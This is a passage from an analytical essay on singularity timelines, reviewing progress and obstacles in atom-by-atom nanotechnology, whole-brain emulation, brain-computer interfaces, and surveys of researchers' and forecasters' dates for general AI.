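| Step | Successes | Yield | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93 per cent | 89 to 96 |
| Place another beside it | 71 of 73 | 97 per cent | 91 to 99 |
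| Extend one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92 per cent | 81 to 97 |
| Extend the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84 per cent | 68 to 93 |

In total, 327 of 351 attempts succeeded. If the steps are independent, all four succeed in about 70 per cent of runs. In nine of the 24 failures, the tool pulled a hydrogen atom off the surface instead, and 11 were one-off results that the team couldn't explain. The largest pattern was an X of nine carbon pairs, or 18 atoms. The pairs stayed in place for days to weeks at 4 kelvin.

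*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, describes tests of the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen. The tool left its carbon behind in only about 54 per cent of attempts, and the team could rarely aim for a particular structure through more than about five steps. The researchers then shortened the tool's legs and replaced its germanium atom with carbon, which grips the carbon pair more tightly. The new tool never left carbon behind and instead pulled a silicon atom off the surface in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

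Smalley's finger problems can therefore be solved for these reactions. Chemists can choose whether a tool lets go or holds on by changing a few of its atoms, and hydrogen on the surrounding surface leaves the tool little else to stick to. Jones's worry about surfaces has some support, though. When Blue and colleagues removed silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the atoms next to the gaps moved and bonded with each other, and a single gap kept shifting even at 4 kelvin. Builders therefore need to choose structures whose atoms will stay in place, as well as suitable tools.

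The evidence has limits. The team identified the carbon structures by comparing microscope images with simulated ones, and the simulated image of the four-carbon chain has a feature that the real image lacks. Cowie and colleagues put this down to the microscope's resolution. Nobody had reported that chain before, so there is no outside example to compare it with. Future Timeline (2026) noted in June that the carbon paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. In a talk that month, *Enabling Atomically Precise Fabrication Through Inverted Mode STM*, Thanabalasingam (2026) called the first paper on the method "recently published", but that may refer only to the preprint. No outside laboratory is known to have repeated any of the results. Freitas and Merkle, who have argued for diamond-building factories for more than two decades, are co-authors.

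Even if every result holds up, the structures lie flat on a surface. Rintamaki lists five milestones toward Drexler's factory: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. The Ottawa team has reached the first and started on the second.

### From 18 atoms to a microgram

If each placement succeeds 93 per cent of the time, 100 in a row all succeed only 0.07 per cent of the time. Even at 97 per cent, the best yield in the table, they all succeed only about 5 per cent of the time. Drexler's arm has four million atoms, so building it from carbon pairs would take about two million placements. For half of the arms to be perfect without repair, only about one placement in three million could fail.

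If the operators could spot and undo every failure, a success rate of 93 per cent per placement would be enough, since 100 placements would take about 108 attempts. If they could fix only 99 of every 100 mistakes, the chance of getting 100 placements right would still rise from 0.07 per cent to 93 per cent, but the chance of getting 10,000 right would be just 0.09 per cent. Cells solve this problem with several layers of repair. The enzymes that copy DNA pick the wrong letter about once in 100,000, and proofreading and later repairs cut that to about one in a billion.

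So far, the Ottawa team has shown one crude repair, using another molecule to remove a loose silicon atom that a reaction sometimes left on the surface. A factory could also build small blocks, throw away the faulty ones and join the rest. If each placement succeeds 93 per cent of the time, a block of five comes out right 70 per cent of the time, so the waste would be modest. But the factory would need a quick way to inspect each block and a joining step that hardly ever fails, and nobody has demonstrated either.

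Speed is a bigger problem. At an assumed one placement a second, a single tip would need about 800 million years to deposit a microgram of carbon. The real procedure is much slower, because the operators take an image after every approach. A machine that reached Drexler's million placements a second would still need 800 years. A billion such machines would take 25 seconds, so the proposal depends on running huge numbers of them at once. Each of the Ottawa molecules also works only once before the operators have to move to a new one, so a factory would need a way to reload its tools.

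Physicists who make quantum computing devices have worked for longer on a simpler version of this problem. They first placed single phosphorus atoms at chosen positions in silicon in 2003. More than two decades later, *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (Schofield, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) still lists writing speed, throughput, positioning and tip reliability as the main obstacles to large systems. Many groups have worked on those obstacles, so better funding alone probably won't remove them quickly.

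### The route through proteins and DNA

In 1981, in his first paper on the subject, Drexler proposed starting with proteins rather than microscopes. Researchers would learn to design proteins and use them to build molecular machinery that could position reactive molecules. Cells can make enormous numbers of copies of a protein once somebody has designed it, so many machines could work in parallel from the start.

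In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argues that AlphaFold and the AI design tools that followed it have removed a longstanding obstacle, the difficulty of protein design, after 40 years of disappointing progress. The machinery he has in mind would hold ordinary reactive molecules and limit their movement so that they could react in only one way. He rejects the picture of tiny fingers that pick up single atoms, which he blames for "a pointless, toxic controversy".

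He is right about the design of individual proteins, such as the computer-designed ones that protected mice against snake toxins. But Drexler himself writes that a long chain of developments remains, through several more generations of materials and devices. Proteins are roughly a thousand times softer than diamond, and an arm's wobble grows with the square root of its softness, so a protein arm would wobble about 30 times as much as a diamond arm of the same shape. The protein machines would therefore have to build stiffer machines, which would build still stiffer ones. Jones doubts this step, and nobody has shown that it works.

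Engineers also build with DNA, because its strands stick together in predictable pairs. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long one of about 7,000 letters into a chosen shape. A small batch yields about 10¹² copies, according to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (Shvydun, Bristot and Sato, 2024). Together the copies weigh several micrograms, so quantity is not a problem for this method.

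DNA origami's weakness is its low precision. A typical flat piece has about 200 points where chemists can attach something, about 7 nanometres apart, which is more than 40 times the length of a carbon bond. In 2010 Nadrian Seeman's group at New York University built an assembly line on such a piece. A walker made of DNA moved past three stations and could collect a gold particle at each, which gave eight possible products. Each particle contained thousands of atoms, so this was assembly by position at a far coarser scale than Drexler's proposals require.

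The Ottawa microscope places carbon atoms precisely but only a pair at a time, while DNA folding makes a trillion objects at once but doesn't control individual bonds. The specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed disagreed about which route was more promising. Drexler, Jones and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone favoured the soft route, which includes DNA folding, and the physicist Philip Moriarty preferred microscopes. Since then, AI protein design has strengthened the case for the soft route, and the Ottawa work has strengthened the case for microscopes.

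### What a superintelligence could shorten

Ajeya Cotra, who studies the future of AI, expects a large population of superhuman AI systems to develop molecular nanotechnology a year or two after it starts inventing technologies. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) splits predictions of this kind into two claims. One is that AI will improve very quickly once it automates its own research, which Epoch's researchers find quite plausible. The other is that enough brilliant workers could then build almost anything within a few years. The researchers complain that almost nobody has examined this second claim for any particular technology.

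Epoch's researchers propose choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do, and working out how long development would take. This doesn't require knowing anything about superintelligence, because if a billion AI systems as good as the best human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The only public example of such a calculation they could think of is Damon Binder's study of solar power, in which robots make solar equipment that could double in quantity in a matter of weeks.

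This kind of analysis can work. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky showed by calculation that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach space, 41 years before one did. But Epoch's researchers admit that they chose examples that had succeeded, and that the failures might look much worse. Drexler's *Nanosystems* is the same kind of analysis, and after 34 years it is still unclear whether it will prove a success or a failure.

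The Ottawa experiments show that calculation can predict which of two bonds will break when their strengths differ enough, but not when they are nearly equal. When the researchers pulled the tool away, they wanted the carbon–germanium bond to break and the carbon–silicon bond to hold. The calculated strengths were 5.200 and 5.139 electronvolts respectively. That difference of about 1 per cent is too small to trust, and if anything it pointed to the wrong result. Only the experiment showed that the carbon usually stayed on the silicon. With the redesigned tool, the calculated difference was about five times as large, and the prediction was right in all 163 attempts.

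A designer could therefore avoid many experiments by choosing reactions with a wide margin. AI could also calculate the close cases more accurately, although the computing power needed for exact quantum calculations rises steeply with the number of atoms. Drexler argues that ordinary simulations can easily model the moving parts of his machines. These simulations usually treat chemical bonds as fixed, so they are more useful for modeling a bearing than for modeling the reaction that makes it.

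The history of the field suggests that better theory alone won't be enough to build molecular nanotechnology. By 2007 Freitas, Merkle and their colleagues had used computers to work out 65 reaction sequences for building diamond with nine kinds of tool. According to Rintamaki, no published experiment had directly followed up that work by 2024. Damian Allis, one of the Ottawa authors, had spent more than 22 years on theory before he saw the results. Theory was well ahead of experiment for most of that time. A superintelligence might have found an easier first reaction, but somebody would still have had to make the molecule, build the microscope and test the reaction.

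AI can speed up laboratory work as well. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes an AI system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that manipulates single molecules. Money would not be a problem. Jones estimated around 2015 that $150 million over ten years would significantly expand the field, and the AI industry now spends that much on equipment and buildings in about two hours. A company could buy hundreds of microscopes and try hundreds of molecules at the same time.

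Experiments that depend on each other's results still have to happen in order, which is one of the limits Amodei described for biology. Suppose the path takes five generations of machines, and each generation needs 50 rounds of building and testing. At a week per round, this takes nearly five years. If robots cut a round to a day, it takes about eight months. If rounds still take a week but better simulation cuts them to ten per generation, it takes about a year. These numbers are only illustrations, but Cotra's year or two requires something like the last two cases.

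Building the first machine that can copy itself would take most of the time. After that, even if the machines doubled only once a week, a microgram of them would become a kilogram in 30 weeks. The total time therefore depends mainly on how many steps come before copying starts, and nobody has a good estimate of that number.

### When it might arrive

| Who | When they said it | What they expect | Date |
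|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler | 1986 | assemblers | about 2016 |
| Nanofactory Collaboration | 2000s | medical nanorobots | perhaps the 2020s |
| Robin Hanson, economist | 2013 | something close to Drexler's factory | 100 to 300 years |
| Drexler and Chris Phoenix | about 2015 | manufacturing advanced enough to change society | possibly within a decade, with heavy investment |
| Jones, Moriarty and Marblestone | about 2015 | the same | later than that |
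| Cotra | quoted in 2026 | molecular nanotechnology | a year or two after superhuman AI begins inventing |

Drexler and Phoenix, who ran a small institute devoted to the subject, made their estimate depend on a condition that nobody met, so the lack of a factory today doesn't refute it. Their estimate and Cotra's differ from the others mainly in how much effort they assume. People who assumed the field would stay its usual size gave dates many decades away, while those who assumed an enormous effort, by governments or by machines, estimated that it would take only years.

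None of these dates rests on a complete plan. According to the Nanofactory Collaboration, the first known attempt to describe a full experimental path to a diamond factory came in 2025. Kurzweil expects nanorobots to connect people's brains to the cloud in the 2030s. For that to happen, the technology would have to go from flat patterns of 18 atoms to mass-produced machines within about thirteen years. It will not do so at the speed of the past 36 years, in which researchers went from arranging 35 loose xenon atoms to bonding 18 carbon atoms. Meeting Kurzweil's date would require AI to speed up the laboratory work enormously, and soon.

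The people Open Philanthropy interviewed agreed that anyone watching the field closely would almost certainly see dangerous abilities coming, unless a government developed them in secret. They were thinking of human researchers, who publish and need years to train. AI systems working inside one company could move faster and more quietly, though they would still have to buy microscopes and make molecules. The warning signs would be runs of thousands of placements without an uncorrected error, and a tool that builds a working part of another tool.

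## How soon the mind could be understood well enough to be engineered

In 2005, Kurzweil expected engineers to learn how to build a mind by studying the brain, and he wanted nanorobots partly to map it from inside its blood vessels. Without such robots, brain scientists have to use slower tools. How much that delays a singularity depends on the engineering goal, and people often conflate three different projects.

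### A theory, a copy and a substitute

A theory of the mind would explain how brains remember, reason and decide. A whole-brain emulation is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to behave as that brain does. A substitute is a machine that does what minds do, built without a theory of the mind or an emulation of a brain. Today's AI is an attempt at a substitute.

Artificial substitutes for the brain have advanced fastest because developers can experiment on them easily. They can score a network's answers automatically, adjust its billions of internal values and repeat the process around the clock. They can also look up any of those values at any time. A neuroscientist has to work with living animals, can record only some of their neurons, and usually has to kill an animal to see how its neurons connect. Far fewer people work on copying brains, too. The *State of Brain Emulation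 Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting neighbouring fields.

Theories of how the brain produces the mind have advanced slowly. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet David Chalmers a case of wine that researchers would find a clear signature of consciousness in the brain within 25 years, and in 2023 he conceded. Consciousness may be an unfairly hard case, but memory is not much better understood. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a survey of 312 neuroscientists, 70.5 per cent of whom agreed that the brain stores long-term memories mainly in the pattern and strength of the connections between neurons. They did not agree on which physical features of those connections hold the information. Nobody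 knows of a code for memory equivalent to the genetic code, in which three letters of DNA specify one building block of a protein.

Good's mechanism requires only a machine that can design machines. If AI takes over AI research, a singularity could come while people still don't know how their own memories work. Kurzweil's version also requires a connection between people and machines so that they can merge. He wants copies of minds for their own sake, too. His father died while in his fifties, and *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil describing a person as a "mind file" with no backup.

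A copied brain could also start a singularity by itself. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines an economy run by emulations of a few hundred very able people, copied in huge numbers and running faster than a biological brain. Such emulations could do AI research too. This route matters most if today's AI stalls, because a faithful copy would be able to do whatever the brain can do that language models can't, including learning from experience.

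### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, a computer scientist who worked for Allen's investment company, disputed Kurzweil's timetable in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves expected none of these to work by 2045.

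Allen and Greaves thought such an understanding was unlikely because science gets harder as it goes deeper, with researchers needing more specialised knowledge and having to keep adding to their theories. They called this the complexity brake. *Existential risk from AI* also quotes them as saying that breakthroughs come irregularly and sometimes overturn what a field had thought was settled. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that closer study of the brain keeps revealing more variation between neurons.

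They argued that duplicating the brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, where a complete diagram of the anatomy does not tell you how the parts work together in flight. On building a mind from scratch, they pointed to systems such as IBM's Watson, which had just beaten the champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!* but gave nonsensical answers outside its own areas.

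Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't be very complicated, because the genome that specifies it is small. The human genome contains about 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, and much of it is repetition. He estimated the part that describes the brain at 12 million bytes around 2002 and 25 million in 2011, which is smaller than many phone apps. He concluded that most of the brain's complexity comes from repeating a few simple designs and then learning from experience.

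In the interview *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?* (O'Keefe, 2013), he then described the repeated design as a module of about 100 neurons that occurs 300 million times in the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain. (That makes 30 billion neurons, almost twice the best counts for the cortex.) In his account, each module learns to recognise a pattern, and the modules form a hierarchy, from those that recognise the crossbar of a letter A up to those that recognise irony. Part of his evidence is that in people born blind, an area that normally handles edges and shading handles language instead.

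The biologist PZ Myers had already answered the repetition argument in Freethought Blogs' *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (2010). He accepted that the cortex repeats similar elements in broad arrays, but wrote that every neuron in those arrays is unique, that these differences matter, and that the genome does not specify them.

Both men have a point, because they are talking about different projects. A short genome does suggest that the recipe for a learner is short, and any recipe that works would be enough to build a substitute, but copying a particular person requires all the differences that growth and experience have added. Having the short recipe would not explain how it works, either, because the genome builds a brain only with the help of living cells, and nobody can calculate from the DNA alone what those cells will do.

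### Who was right about what

Brain science since 2011 fits the complexity brake. In 2023 a large consortium that included the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which Allen had founded, published a first catalogue of brain cell types, with more than 3,000 in humans and more than 5,000 in mice. The cortex could still use one shared method throughout, but no laboratory has confirmed Kurzweil's version of it.

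Allen and Greaves were wrong about how AI depends on brain science. They wrote that people could not create the software for a singularity without a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Developers have since stacked dozens of nearly identical layers, trained them on enormous amounts of text, and produced systems that solve famous problems in mathematics. This roughly matches what Kurzweil had in mind. In *A conversation on creating a mind* (Kurzweil, 2022), a dialogue he evidently wrote around 2012, he gave three reasons why AI still lagged behind people. The hardware was too weak, programs could not build their own hierarchy of patterns, and nobody had worked out how to educate them. Neural networks have since overcome much of the second problem, and text from the internet has provided the education.

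Kurzweil was less accurate about the method. He expected success to come from hierarchical hidden Markov models, a statistical technique he had used for speech recognition, but even speech recognition researchers have since abandoned them for neural networks. He also expected question-answering systems "that really work" within three to five years, but they took about ten.

Within days of the 2011 article, Lincoln Cannon raised another objection in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011), arguing that a scanner can copy something its owner does not understand. Kurzweil had made a similar argument about ten years earlier, but he said engineers would have to understand a brain's local processes to copy it. They would need to know what each kind of neuron and connection does, though not how the whole produces thought. Long study of one small animal has shown how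 hard it is to understand even the local processes.

### What copying a brain involves

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom set out the engineering in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). The process has four main steps:

1. **Scan.** Technicians preserve a brain chemically, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope.
2. **Trace.** Software follows each neuron from slice to slice and marks the synapses, the points where one neuron signals to another. People correct the mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.
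3. **Model.** Researchers write equations for how each neuron and synapse behaves, and set the values in them from recordings of living brains.
4. **Run.** A computer calculates all the neurons together, connected to a real or simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

Running such a model doesn't by itself make it an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues follow Sandberg and Bostrom in separating a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which has to produce them through the same internal causes. In their example, a language model trained on somebody's diary might imitate the writer's style very well. If asked about a childhood event that the diary left out, it would probably invent one, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or know that it didn't.

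Nobody knows how much detail the model needs. Most of the experts at the workshop behind the roadmap guessed that it would need a level of detail somewhere between the firing of individual neurons and the chemistry inside them. The roadmap estimates that simulating a human brain at those levels would take from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations a second, a ten-millionfold spread. According to the review *Biostasis*, some researchers think ordinary computers won't work, because the hardware's own parts would have to affect each other as neurons do.

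The survey of neuroscientists shows the same uncertainty. A majority thought that reading out a memory would require knowing the types and positions of at least some individual molecules. Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but very little of its chemistry, so if that majority is right, a standard connectome lacks information needed to read out memories.

There is better evidence that memories survive in the brain's structure at all. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their long-term memories intact. In one experiment, worms trained before freezing still showed the learned behaviour after thawing. No other laboratory has repeated the result, according to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, a paper co-written by the researcher who ran the experiment.

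### Forty years with the worm

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the traditional count. In 1986 John White and colleagues published its wiring after about 15 years of work, much of it spent tracing neurons by hand across printed photographs. Researchers have since made about ten complete maps from individual worms. Any laptop can run a model of that size, but no one has yet emulated a worm.

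OpenWorm, a volunteer project, began trying to simulate a worm in 2011, and its model can crawl. The most complete model so far, BAAIWorm, came out in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's neurons, each with realistic electrical properties, and they steer a simulated body towards an attractive chemical in a zigzag like the real worm's. The real animal also feeds, sleeps, looks for mates and learns to avoid what made it ill.

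Progress has been slow partly because researchers cannot tell from the wiring what the neurons do. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues switched on neurons in the worm's head one at a time and watched how the others responded, covering 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took routes that researchers would not have predicted from the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act at a distance. The worm's genes encode more than 300 such signalling molecules, and Zanichelli and colleagues found no model that includes them. As many as 40 to 50 per cent of the connections can also vary between worms of the same age and sex.

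The worm has also been hard to record because it bends as it moves, which makes individual neurons difficult to follow. The largest recordings capture about half of its neurons at once for 16 minutes. One team pooled recordings from 284 worms and trained neural networks to predict what the neurons would do next. The predictions held for up to about 20 seconds. The team estimated that it would need roughly 8,400 worms to extend them to about two minutes.

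So far, the evidence from the worm supports Allen's bird analogy against Cannon. But the obstacle is mostly a shortage of measurements, and a well-funded team could make far more of them.

### Flies, mice and people

| | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | complete, about ten times | about half |
| Zebrafish larva | about 100,000 | whole brain imaged, tracing under way | about 80 per cent |
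| Adult fruit fly | about 140,000 | complete | tens of thousands |
| Mouse | about 70 million | one cubic millimetre, 0.2 per cent of the brain | about 1 million |
| Human | about 86 billion | one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | tiny samples, in patients |

Simulating the fly's brain has gone better than simulating the worm's. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the complete wiring of an adult female fly's brain, with more than 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and his colleagues used the map to build a model in which every neuron follows the same very simple rule. The model correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. Such simple neurons may be good enough for the fly because most of its neurons communicate in brief pulses. Most of the worm's neurons use gradual changes in voltage, and the worm relies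 unusually heavily on chemicals that drift between neurons. If so, the difficulty of simulating the worm is a misleading guide to how hard other brains will be.

In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems, where Shiu works, released a video of a simulated fly that walked, groomed and fed under the control of a model of this kind. Enthusiasts called it the first brain upload. Critics replied that the model covered the brain but not the nerve cord that runs the legs, so the brain model only gave commands such as when to walk or turn, and separate software produced the movements. The model's connections were also fixed, so the simulated fly could not learn. Researchers finished mapping a male fly's brain and nerve cord together in 2025, which should let them replace some of that software with a model of the fly's actual wiring.

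The main achievement in the mouse is a map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which a consortium called MICrONS published in April 2025. It covers about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Before slicing the tissue, the team recorded the activity of tens of thousands of these neurons while the mouse watched videos, so researchers have the rare combination of structure and activity from a single animal. Later that year a team including the Allen Institute simulated an entire mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. But nobody has mapped the wiring of a whole mouse cortex, so the team generated most of the individual connections from statistical rules.

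In the human sample, people have fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons.

### What a human map would cost

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm map cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion, which is about what the AI industry is spending on equipment and buildings every four days. Mapping a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion. Both figures are probably too low, because mammalian neurons are larger and branch more intricately than those of a fish larva.

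The price fell 165-fold in about forty years, so it halved roughly every five and a half years. If that continued, a map of a human brain would cost about $100 billion around 2060. The price probably hasn't fallen steadily, though, since software only became good at tracing neurons during the past decade.

AI has already shortened this part of the work. The newest tracing methods make at most a tenth as many of the most important kinds of error. Checking their results now costs about as much as imaging the tissue, so even if AI did all the checking for free, the combined cost would only halve. Further savings have to come from faster imaging. One promising method swells the tissue so that ordinary light microscopes can see the synapses, and it also lets researchers label particular proteins.

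Storing a scan of a human brain looks difficult but possible. Imaged at a resolution of 10 nanometres, the brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or up to 2.8 billion one-terabyte drives. New compression methods shrink such images by as much as 128 times. Running a model built from the scan might be easier than making it. Zanichelli's figures imply that simulating a human brain with the simplest neuron models would take 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which puts Kurzweil's estimate of 10¹⁶ at the low end. The model would fill the memory of 4,500 to 9,000 of the large AI chips on sale in 2025, and the leading AI companies own many times that number. Passing signals between the chips quickly enough would be harder.

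Recording a living human brain remains the biggest obstacle. No technique can record the activity of most of the neurons in a mammal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that one will appear in the foreseeable future. They propose learning how brain structure predicts activity in worms, flies and fish, then applying those rules to mammals, whose brains researchers can map but not fully record, though nobody knows whether the rules will carry over.

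### The dates neuroscientists give

Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues asked by which year there would have been an emulation of at least one worm, one mouse and one human. They defined an emulation as a digital brain that reproduces the original's internal causes so closely that its behaviour would be "indistinguishable from the biological version on which it was based". Each person gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident. These are the median answers:

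| | 10 per cent | 50 per cent | 90 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median neuroscientist thus expects the first worm to be emulated in the year Kurzweil predicts for the singularity. The date for emulating a human is rough because the survey form had no options between 2095 and 2125, so anyone who thought 2112 would have had to choose one of them. Only about 10 per cent of respondents put the chance of ever emulating a human below one in ten.

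The survey has weaknesses. About 8 per cent of the people invited responded, and a quarter of those stopped before the end. Most came from a conference on computational neuroscience, whose attendees may be more comfortable with the idea than other biologists. They answered between August and October 2024, before AI's recent results in mathematics, and the question did not specify whether to assume that AI would do much of the research. Somebody who expects superintelligence by 2030 would reasonably give much earlier dates, though Amodei, who expects AI to do much of the research, still left mind copying out of his compressed century as too hard.

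In 2014, Sandberg instead estimated the date with a simulation that drew random values for the computing an emulation needs, the speed at which computers improve, and the time at which scanning and neuroscience would be ready. The median date for the first human emulation was around 2060. Much of the gap between that and 2125 may come from funding, because a simulation of this kind assumes the work is funded, while neuroscientists answering a survey have seen how unreliable funding can be.

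The failure of earlier predictions is a reason to prefer the later dates. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it would be possible to simulate a human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which he helped found, spent about €600 million between 2013 and 2023. It produced useful databases and software but did not simulate a human brain.

In June 2008 the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted an issue to the singularity and asked prominent scientists about it. Gordon Moore said it would never happen. The psychologist Steven Pinker saw not the slightest reason to believe in one, and he remains sceptical about superintelligence. Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, doubted that it would happen in the next couple of centuries. By 2023 he was telling interviewers that AI's progress terrified him and that machines might soon leave people far behind.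 Language models, not brain science, had changed his mind. In the 2008 issue the journalist John Horgan argued that neuroscientists had not cracked the neural code, the rules by which patterns of firing carry meaning, which remains true today.

### Connecting a brain to a computer

Kurzweil's merger needs a link between brain and machine, which could be built without emulating a brain. He told O'Keefe that someone in the 2030s who needed a billion extra pattern recognisers for a few seconds would get them from the cloud, much as a phone gets extra computing power, using tiny devices that had entered the brain through the bloodstream.

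Existing links are far cruder, though they have improved. In 2002 a person could send a computer about 2 bits a minute by brain signals alone, and by 2006 about 40 bits, or five letters. Enthusiasts extrapolated that such links would be as fast as speech by 2020. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported that a man paralysed by motor neurone disease could speak through 256 electrodes in his brain at about 32 words a minute, with 97.5 per cent of the words correct. Ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute. Other teams had reached 62 and 78 words a minute in 2023, but with many more errors.

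These devices pick up the brain's commands to the muscles of speech, so they decode attempts to talk rather than thoughts. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, implanted its first device in a person in January 2024. It has 1,024 electrodes, or one for every 84 million neurons in the brain. Synchron's device comes closest to Kurzweil's route through the bloodstream. It is a mesh tube several centimetres long with 16 electrodes, which surgeons thread through a vein until it lies beside the brain area that controls movement.

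Sending information into the brain is harder. More than a million deaf people hear through cochlear implants, which stimulate the hearing nerve at about twenty points. Kurzweil mentions such devices to argue that people with computers in their brains would still be conscious. No device can put a new idea or the memory of a fact into anyone's cortex.

Since 2008 the number of neurons that electrodes can record at once in animals has risen from a few hundred to several thousand. If that is roughly a fifteenfold gain, the number has doubled about every four years, and at that rate it would reach a million in the late 2050s. Light-based methods can already record a million neurons at once in mice, but they require genetically modified neurons and a window in the skull. Kurzweil's timetable therefore depends on someone inventing a different kind of device within the next few years.

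He could fall back on the weaker claim he made to O'Keefe, that phones are already brain extenders even though few of them are physically connected to anyone. A healthy person can talk to an AI about five times as fast as the Davis patient could speak through his implant, without surgery. Until implants are faster than speech, they will mostly attract people who have lost their voices.

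## How far off it is according to surveys and forecasters

Pollsters rarely ask AI researchers when a singularity will come. They ask instead about steps towards one, such as when machines will do every task better than people or when an AI company could manage without programmers. Anyone who wants a date for the singularity has to add a guess about how long the remaining steps would take.

The question closest to asking about a singularity comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). Between 20 April and 11 May it asked them how AI would rank in 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, the writer Nate Silver's ranking of inventions by how much they change society. Credit cards are at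 level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. Experts gave level 10 an average chance of 11 per cent, and superforecasters 8.5 per cent. Both groups thought level 8 the most likely, at about 35 per cent. A singularity would surely reach level 10, but so would an equally large change that people could foresee and steer, so the chance experts would give a singularity by 2040 is presumably below 11 per cent.

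### Two wordings, 69 years apart

Researchers' forecasts depend greatly on how the question is worded. For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. It asked some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asked others when machines could take over every occupation completely. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the combined answers gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116.

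Those answers contradict each other. An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation at the same time. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts told people to consider only what would be feasible. The order of the questions may explain part of it. People in the occupations group first gave dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon, and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first will probably lead people to give a later date than thinking about "tasks" in general.

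AI Impacts also asked half the people for the years by which they would be 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident that the event would have happened, and the other half how likely it was by certain years. The second group's answers have tended to imply later dates, though a person with a settled opinion would give matching answers to both questions.

To get a single date, AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The average hides wide disagreement between individuals, which AI Impacts acknowledges. In AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Tom Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations and proposed reporting a range, with a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103. His range is less misleading than a single year, but it doesn't show which of the two wordings came closer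 to what the researchers believe.

### The current dates

AI Impacts published its fourth survey in September 2026, and *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report from Portfolio, gives the main results. The other current dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), and the list of AGI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus as of 26 July.

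| Who answered | When | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers (Portfolio) | December 2024 | machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| The same survey | December 2024 | machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |
| Expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
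| Superforecasters on that panel | April–May 2026 | the same | 2047, if it happens before 2100 |
| About 1,800 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | "weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| About 1,900 Metaculus forecasters | July 2026 | the first general AI system | October 2032 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo (AI Futures Project) | April 2026 | an AI company would rather lay off all its programmers than stop using AI to code | mid-2028 |
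| Eli Lifland (AI Futures Project) | April 2026 | the same | mid-2030 |

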